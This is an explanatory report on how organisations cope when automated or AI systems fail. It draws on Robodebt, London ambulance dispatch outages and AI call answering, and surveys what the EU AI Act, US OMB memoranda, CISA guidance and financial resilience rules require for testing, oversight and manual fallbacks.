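Australia's Robodebt scheme kept running for more than four years while producing wrong results. It used automated rules, not machine learning. The government wanted to recover overpaid benefits, some from as far back as 2010, so its software compared the income people had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, which the tax records didn't show. The software therefore divided the annual figure evenly across the year, a method officials called income averaging.

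In a simplified example, a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. While out of work, she correctly receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Averaging her earnings over the year makes it look as though she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit to zero, so the software calculates that she owes A$6,500.

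Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later inquiry, makes the same point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Income averaging treats earnings as steady all year, but many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and for students the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated discrepancies and could ask an employer for payroll records. The scheme instead required recipients to prove that they owed nothing, often with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, the department used the average. This removed most of the work that had limited how many debts the department could raise. It had been investigating about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and by late 2016 it was sending about that many letters a week.

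The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, or about A$2,000 each (The New Daily, 2023). A royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

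People could appeal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous first-level tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running. But each decision cancelled or changed only one person's debt. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and the department kept averaging other people's incomes without taking the question to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public.

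Counting successful appeals would also have given a misleading error rate. Suppose an office issues 10,000 debts, all wrong. If 5 percent of recipients appeal and all win, the office has 500 reversals and may conclude that 95 percent of its debts were right. To estimate the true rate, it would have to recalculate a random sample of debts from payslips, including debts that nobody had disputed.

Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, the month the Federal Court ruled against the practice. According to The New Daily, the royal commission heard that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. More clerks checking individual debts would have prevented many errors, but somebody also needed the authority and willingness to stop the scheme. The government settled with the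 victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020 and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

Machine learning could make such a mistake harder to expose. The flaw in income averaging was the same in every case, and a lawyer could explain it in two sentences. If a model had flagged people for thousands of different combinations of reasons, they would have had more trouble showing that they were victims of one fault. Amsterdam avoided this problem by measuring the errors of Smart Check, a model for choosing which benefit applications to investigate, before relying on it. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that the city had adjusted the model to reduce bias on past cases, but found new biases when it tried the model on live applications. The city dropped the model, and still had caseworkers who could choose which applications to investigate.

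### Two failures of London's ambulance computers

Ambulance services return to paper when their computers fail, and London's has done so in very different circumstances. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes the first case, which involved new software for choosing which ambulance to send. For months, staff had used it alongside paper. They entered each call on the computer, printed it, and could correct an ambulance's recorded position or choose a different ambulance.

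On 26 October 1992, managers removed the paper, rearranged the control room, and had staff use only the ambulances that the computer proposed. The software needed almost perfect information about each ambulance's location and status, but radio black spots and wrongly pressed buttons prevented this. It sent two ambulances to some incidents, and to others it sent one that wasn't the nearest. People whose ambulance hadn't come rang again, which lengthened the queue. Error messages scrolled off the screens faster than staff could deal with them, and the growing list slowed the computer further. At the peak, callers waited an average of about ten minutes for an answer, although the service carried fewer patients than on a normal October day.

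The computer had worked as its designers intended, but staff could no longer correct its information. They went back to the mixture of computer and paper they had been using only days before. On 4 November the computer crashed. A programming error had been using up a little of the server's memory every time an ambulance went out, and the backup server, which nobody had tested properly, didn't take over. Staff switched entirely to paper, and they managed because it was the early hours of the morning and there were few calls. The inquiry noted that no coroner had concluded that a late ambulance had killed anyone, despite newspaper stories about deaths.

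When London Ambulance Service's dispatch system failed on New Year's Day 2017, staff switched to paper but couldn't keep up, even though they had trained with it. The service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the failure to an upgrade 18 months earlier, which had stopped a database from emptying its deleted files properly. Shortly after midnight on the busiest night of the year, this slowed the system until it was unusable. Staff used a card index with the same triage questions as the software, so they didn't have to learn a new way of questioning callers, but writing everything down took much longer.

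The service usually gets 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., and more than 2,500 on New Year's Day. It asked neighbouring ambulance services for help, but they were also busy with New Year's calls. It then diverted calls automatically, and other agencies answered 494 of them. The computer was available again within 90 minutes, but full recovery took another four hours because staff had to transfer the paper records while still taking calls. Reviewers found that one patient who died may have had delayed treatment. They identified no other significant effect on patients.

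In April 2017 the same service worked on paper overnight and until 1:30 p.m. during maintenance, with no measurable delays. It usually receives roughly 240 calls an hour in the daytime, but at New Year's it received more than 400. The card index therefore worked well on an ordinary morning but couldn't handle the New Year's load. A drill at a quiet time can show that staff know how to use the cards, but the service also needs to find out how many calls an hour would make them fall behind, and to start diverting calls before that point.

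### Reaching a person when AI answers the phone

An AI failure harms emergency callers less if they are already talking to a person. In Copenhagen, software checked calls for signs of cardiac arrest while a dispatcher spoke to the caller. If such software stops, the dispatcher stops getting alerts but carries on with the call.

AI systems often speak to callers directly on non-emergency lines. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that Aurelian had put a voice assistant into more than a dozen American dispatch centres. The assistant takes calls about issues such as noise and parking, and transfers the caller to a dispatcher when it recognises an emergency. People sometimes call the wrong line, and a complaint about a noisy neighbour may turn out to be about a man beating his wife.

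Suppose an assistant takes 500 calls a day, 1 percent of them are emergencies, and it recognises 95 percent of those. It will miss one emergency every four days on average. If half of the callers it misunderstands reach a dispatcher by pressing a key, it will miss one every eight days. The key has to work without the AI system, because a caller may need it most when the assistant has misheard. Some callers won't manage to press anything. A stroke can take away a person's speech, and a child may not know what to ask for. The phone system could also transfer a call to a dispatcher when the assistant has understood nothing for, say, 15 seconds.

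The New Orleans tool, which answers 911 calls only when every operator is busy, is a harder case because a caller who asks for a person may have to wait for one. Without the tool, the same caller would wait in a queue without being asked any questions. An AI system can answer hundreds of people at once, and in 1992 it could have spared Londoners the ten minutes of ringing. But it would have lacked the ambulances' locations, and by treating every repeat call as a new incident, it could have sent even more duplicate ambulances.

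A service that uses AI to answer calls can make it easier for human operators to take over by copying London's card index. If the AI system asks the questions on the operators' cards in the same order, an operator who takes over a call can see which question comes next. Following the cards gives up some of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive, but it uses questions the service already trusts.

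### The right to a human alternative

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) sets out what people should be able to expect from automated systems. The last of its five principles, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", is that people should be able to choose a person instead of an automated system "where appropriate", and to reach one quickly if the system fails, makes an error, or produces a decision they want to contest.

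The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* includes examples of systems that worked as intended for most people. Colorado required people claiming unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone, which shut out those who didn't have one. A hospital's software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's, so she couldn't get pain relief. Even after she discovered the cause, her doctors were afraid to override the system.

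The document sets out in detail what a human alternative requires. An organisation should test whether people who have trouble with the automated system can actually use the human route, because they are the most likely to need it. It should also publish average and maximum waiting times. If a system can cut off someone's wages or control access to a building, help should be available immediately. When a person overturns an automated decision, the organisation should correct every linked record, undo the consequences, and take steps to prevent the same error in future decisions, which did not happen after Robodebt appeals.

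The principle also leaves a lot open, since "where appropriate" depends on reasonable expectations and the Blueprint says its principles may not suit some government uses, including parts of law enforcement. The Blueprint was never binding, and since the change of administration in January 2025 it has survived on an archived website with a notice that the material is "frozen in time". Some of its ideas have reached state law. *OSTP Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an appendix to an online handbook, links it to California's AB 3030, which requires healthcare providers to tell patients when AI has written a message to them about their health and to explain how to contact a person. Neither requirement applies if a licensed clinician has reviewed the message.

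A fallback for an organisation and a fallback for an individual solve different problems. London's ambulance service could work from a card index without its computer, and the service decided when to switch. A right to reach a human is for someone whose case the system gets wrong while it works normally for everyone else, so the affected person must be able to invoke it. An office can have excellent paper procedures for an outage and still give claimants no way to dispute a decision, or the reverse.

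New claims and appeals compete for staff when something goes wrong. During an outage, managers will be tempted to move the people who hear appeals onto new claims. After a silent failure, thousands of people may want to appeal in the same week. If each appeal takes 30 minutes, 4,000 appeals would occupy 50 people for a 40-hour week. An office that can identify everyone affected by the fault should correct their cases together, without waiting for them to appeal.

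Letting claimants choose a person to decide their claim can help an office cope when its AI fails, because staff will have had practice deciding claims without AI. These cases may be unusual, because people with complicated lives have more reason to avoid the automated route, so staff would also need some routine ones. An office that closes its telephone line because only 4 percent of claimants use it also loses the staff who still know how to decide a claim from the beginning.

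## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Rules written for AI mostly concern the system itself. Suppliers have to test it, and organisations that use it have to supervise it. Hardly any of these rules require an ambulance service, for example, to keep a card index as a backup and practise using it. Continuity rules, which are strictest in finance, concern the service, and they apply whether a bank's payments depend on a language model, ordinary software or clerks.

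### Who has to comply, and from when

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The four most relevant provisions, whose current text is on the European Commission's website, are Article 9 on testing, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 15 on accuracy and robustness, and Article 26 on the duties of organisations that use AI. In the United States, the White House budget office (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies in a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

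*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary guidance on using AI in the systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and traffic lights. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, produced it with seven other agencies. NIST is preparing further advice for critical infrastructure. In finance, the main rules are the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the operational resilience rules of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority.

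| Instrument | Binding? | On whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26 | Yes | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | US federal agencies | April 2025, with a year to show compliance |
| Guidance on operational technology | No | Operators of critical infrastructure | Published 3 December 2025 |
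| NIST infrastructure profile | No | Operators of critical infrastructure | In preparation since April 2026 |
| DORA | Yes | Financial firms in the EU | 17 January 2025 |
| UK operational resilience rules | Yes | Banks, insurers and some other financial firms | March 2022, in full from 31 March 2025 |

None of these binds the New Orleans call centre, which belongs to a city rather than the federal government. In the EU, its crash tool would count as high-risk, because the Act lists AI that sorts emergency calls. The list also includes AI that decides who gets public benefits or ranks emergency patients. A company that breaks the rules for such systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

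These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. If a supplier puts a system on the market before the new dates, the duties apply only once the supplier significantly changes the design, and until then it can keep selling the same model. A private water company could therefore buy an old design in 2029 and remain outside these rules.

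High-risk systems intended for public authorities get no such permanent exemption. Their suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. A benefits office buying a system now would be wise to follow that advice, since it will probably still be using the system in 2030.

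Some AI in power and transport falls outside these articles. Cars and aircraft come under their own safety laws, which are supposed to adopt similar requirements eventually. For electricity and water supply, the Act covers only "safety components". The 2026 amendment excludes AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A solar forecast that determines how much generating capacity a grid keeps in reserve is hard to classify, because its purpose is efficiency but a large error could contribute to a power cut. The Commission has drafted guidelines on such questions, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

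### Testing for the intended purpose

Article 9 requires the supplier to test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service, to show that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. The supplier must choose the measures and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, so it can't decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

The Act lets the supplier set the thresholds. Suppose one supplier's call-sorting tool may miss at most 1 percent of urgent calls, and another's may miss 5 percent. By the 3/n rule, the stricter supplier needs five times as many urgent calls without a miss to support its claim. An inspector could easily check that each supplier had set a threshold in advance. But people could disagree about whether 5 percent is "appropriate to the intended purpose", and the standards that might settle the question are late.

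The supplier must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measure it used. This is useful but wouldn't have prevented the trouble with Epic's first sepsis model, whose published figures used a definition of sepsis that was of little use to hospitals. Article 9 makes tests in real-world conditions optional. Article 26 doesn't require a hospital to test the system on its own patients, but it does make the hospital responsible for ensuring that any input data it controls is suitable.

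US federal agencies, which know the conditions in which they will use AI, have to do more of this work themselves. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* lists testing before deployment among the practices that agencies had a year to adopt. An agency that can't see inside a supplier's model may test it by sending it queries and examining the answers. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for example if it would seriously obstruct critical work.

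CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to test an AI system first on equipment reserved for testing, where a rough simulation allows many quick trials. Operators should then use more realistic setups that are still separate from the live plant. These can include "hardware in the loop", in which real equipment, such as a controller, runs against a simulation of the rest of the plant. The AI system should enter the live plant only after sufficient testing in these setups, and operators should then test it further there.

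The guidance doesn't specify how many trials are sufficient. In its worked example, an imaginary company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to reduce downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent, and false alarms should be "rare". The example sets no limit on how many failures the AI may miss. A system could plausibly meet the downtime and cost targets while missing one failure in five, including the most dangerous ones.

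### Monitoring the system in use

Organisations that use high-risk AI in the EU will have to monitor it according to the supplier's instructions and report serious incidents immediately. They will also have to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for a benefits office. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and some of the alleged debts were older still, so claimants would have needed much older records.

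A user that has reason to think a system poses an unacceptable risk must also suspend it. This is the right rule for an organisation with a fallback, but an office that couldn't decide urgent claims without the system would have to choose between breaking the law and harming claimants. The duty is therefore much more useful to the public if someone has also made sure the office can keep working during a suspension.

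If EU financial law already regulates a financial firm's internal governance, the firm meets the monitoring duty in Article 26 of the EU AI Act by following those rules. The firm may still miss a model that has begun refusing the wrong loans if its general controls don't cover AI well.

In the United States, OMB requires agencies to plan how to stop using high-impact AI that isn't performing at an appropriate level. Its later memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 2026 to set up a way for staff to report language-model outputs that break the government's principles on truthfulness and neutrality. These reports could reveal silent failures, but only those that staff notice.

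The guidance on operational technology gives more detail on what to monitor. Operators should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log inputs and outputs, and set limits on safe behaviour so that they can detect drift. They should also compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults to see whether nearly every alarm would be false. The agencies urge particular caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

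The United States requires grid control rooms to have a separate monitor for their alarm software. This rule is much narrower but easier to enforce, because an engineer can stop the alarm program on a test system and see whether the monitor gives a warning.

### Providing a fallback

The AI Act does more to ensure that people can stop a system than to ensure that they can carry on without it. Article 14 requires suppliers to enable overseers, as appropriate, to ignore or reverse the system's output and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar control. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It allows suppliers to achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but it requires neither redundancy nor such plans.

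Even a supplier that provides a fail-safe plan may leave the user without a service. *Recital 75* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something is abnormal. But if a tool that answers emergency calls interrupts itself, someone still has to answer the callers. A chapter of the *Robustness guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, covers redundancy and backup plans, but such guidelines don't make Article 15's options mandatory.

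The supplier's risk assessment largely excludes staff shortages too. Article 9 limits it to risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information, and a supplier can't use design to stop a user employing 25 clerks instead of 50. Article 27 comes closest to requiring users to have a fallback. It requires public bodies to assess the effects of high-risk AI on people's rights and describe what they will do if the risks materialise, but it exempts AI used in critical infrastructure. The EU's NIS2 cyber-security directive separately requires many energy, transport and health organisations to plan for business continuity, including backups and disaster recovery, but it doesn't specifically require a way of working without AI.

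American agencies need a plan to discontinue failing AI, but the plan could cover who switches the system off and not how the agency will then decide its claims. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* describes what the memorandum means for healthcare, and adds that agencies should have fail-safe mechanisms and give people harmed by a decision a timely human review. These reviews help individuals and would give the reviewers some practice at deciding cases. The memorandum excludes national security systems, so it didn't require the Pentagon to prepare for losing Claude on its classified networks.

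Among the AI documents, CISA and ASD's ACSC give the most complete advice on fallbacks. They say operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as an agreed minimum level of performance or safety. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system.

Suppose a water company uses AI to set the dose of chlorine. It could keep its old controller connected, which adjusts the dose to the flow of water by a fixed formula. If a sensor showed chlorine outside a safe range for two minutes, the old controller would take over and a member of staff would get an alarm. The guidance leaves the company to set the range and the time limit. An inspector could check that the company had set them and watch the switch happen in a test.

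This works only if the supplier hasn't removed the old controls. The agencies therefore advise operators to specify in their contracts when AI features can be turned off, and that the operator controls the switch. Operators should also ask whether the equipment can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier, and require the supplier to tell them if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice. These terms are much easier to get before buying the equipment than during a failure.

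The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. They point out that these models can invent plausible but false information, and expect companies to use them mainly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant. Although language models have improved greatly since December 2025, a plant operator would still need evidence that dangerous mistakes were extremely rare, and getting it could take millions of trials. The advice therefore still seems sound for decisions such as whether to override a pressure alarm, and it doesn't rule out using a model to summarise maintenance records.

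NIST may eventually make some of this more concrete. Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* (2026) announces a profile that will adapt NIST's AI risk framework to critical infrastructure and cover graceful degradation, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing. Its examples include optimisation systems that degrade gracefully while alerting human supervisors, and robots with simple fail-safe controllers of the kind used in Simplex. The sectors include energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The concept note invites contributions but sets no requirements.

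### What financial firms have to prove

Financial regulators require British banks to identify their important business services, those whose loss could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. For each service, a bank must set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it can accept, measured in time and, where useful, in other ways. It must list the people, processes, technology, buildings and information that the service needs, and test whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Since 31 March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in such scenarios.

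Suppose a bank decides that no customer's payment should be more than 24 hours late. An AI system checks 50,000 payments a day for fraud, and staff could check 5,000. If the bank lost the AI supplier for a month, the backlog would grow by about 45,000 payments a day, and the bank would soon exceed its 24-hour tolerance. It could fix this by keeping simple rules that clear low-risk payments, contracting with a second supplier, or hiring many more staff. The regulators let the bank choose, but it must be able to show that its arrangement works.

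If a bank measures its tolerance for disruption only in hours, it would miss failures that don't interrupt the service, such as an AI system approving fraudulent payments on time. The bank can also set a limit on the number of wrong payments. The Financial Conduct Authority's guidance lists corrupted or manipulated data among the scenarios to consider.

DORA is more specific about technology and suppliers. Financial firms in the EU must keep a register of their contracts for digital services. Most firms must test their continuity plans for important functions at least once a year, including the switch from the main system to the backup. For services that support an important function, they also need a sufficiently tested exit plan that identifies alternatives. DORA doesn't single AI out, but these duties cover AI that a firm buys as a digital service. With such a register and exit plan, the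 Pentagon's leaders would have been less likely to be surprised by how much they depended on one model.

DORA also lets European authorities supervise technology companies that many financial firms rely on. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervising these clouds addresses part of the risk that many firms will lose the same AI service at once, because AI developers rent much of their computing from them. However, a fault in a developer's own software could still affect all its customers.

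These rules are stricter than anything in the AI documents, but it is hard to know how well they work. British firms set their own tolerances and write their own assessments, which they give to the regulators rather than the public. A bank could choose a generous tolerance or an easy scenario, and outsiders could tell only if the bank later had a long outage.

### Keeping people competent

Article 26 requires users of high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Requiring authority is valuable because the fictional nurse who couldn't find anyone able to override a scheduling system needed someone who had it. But the competence required is only for overseeing the AI system, so a clerk could understand the system's weaknesses well and still be unable to decide a claim from scratch.

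Suppliers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is hard to measure and may not help much.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the standards for testing compliance are still being written. An inspector could ask for a training certificate, or plant wrong outputs among real ones and count how many the overseers catch. Planting wrong outputs takes far more resources but shows whether the oversight works.

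Article 4 of the Act, which covers all AI and not just high-risk systems, has become weaker. It used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support the development of this literacy, and the European Union states that they needn't guarantee any particular level. The EU made the change because, it said, a strict duty burdened smaller firms. The weaker duty may be fair to small firms that use AI only for simple tasks such as writing menus, but it leaves inspectors almost nothing to check.

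Among the publishers of the AI documents, only CISA and ASD's ACSC warn plainly that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check the AI system against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a temperature sensor or the sound of a machine, and to know what to do when the two disagree. They also say that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training. This is probably truer of people who make part of the decision themselves than of those who only approve what the AI system recommends. The guidance does not set hours of practice or a test of manual skill.

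### Whether anyone must prove that people can work without AI

An inspector could quickly verify several of these duties by checking whether the logs go back six months, whether the supplier set its thresholds before the test, whether the stop button works, and when a bank last switched to its backup. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the AI Act also specifically requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. Other requirements, such as being "as resilient as possible" or having "an appropriate level" of accuracy, mean little until standards define them.

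None of the AI laws or guidance requires an organisation to prove that its staff can run the service without AI. The British financial rules require proof that the service can continue, but a bank could meet them with a second AI system even if none of its staff could run the service themselves. Rules for reactor operators and airline pilots require them to keep practising, and reactor operators must also pass regular tests. These rules apply to particular licensed jobs, and no equivalent covers benefits clerks or emergency call handlers.

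It would make more sense to require organisations to prove that their chosen fallback can deliver the minimum service level than to impose a general duty to keep manual skills. A general duty would be wasteful, because some work can wait and simpler software can do some of the rest. If a benefits office names its staff as the fallback, it could be required to decide one day's urgent claims without AI each year and show the inspector how many it finished and how many it got wrong.
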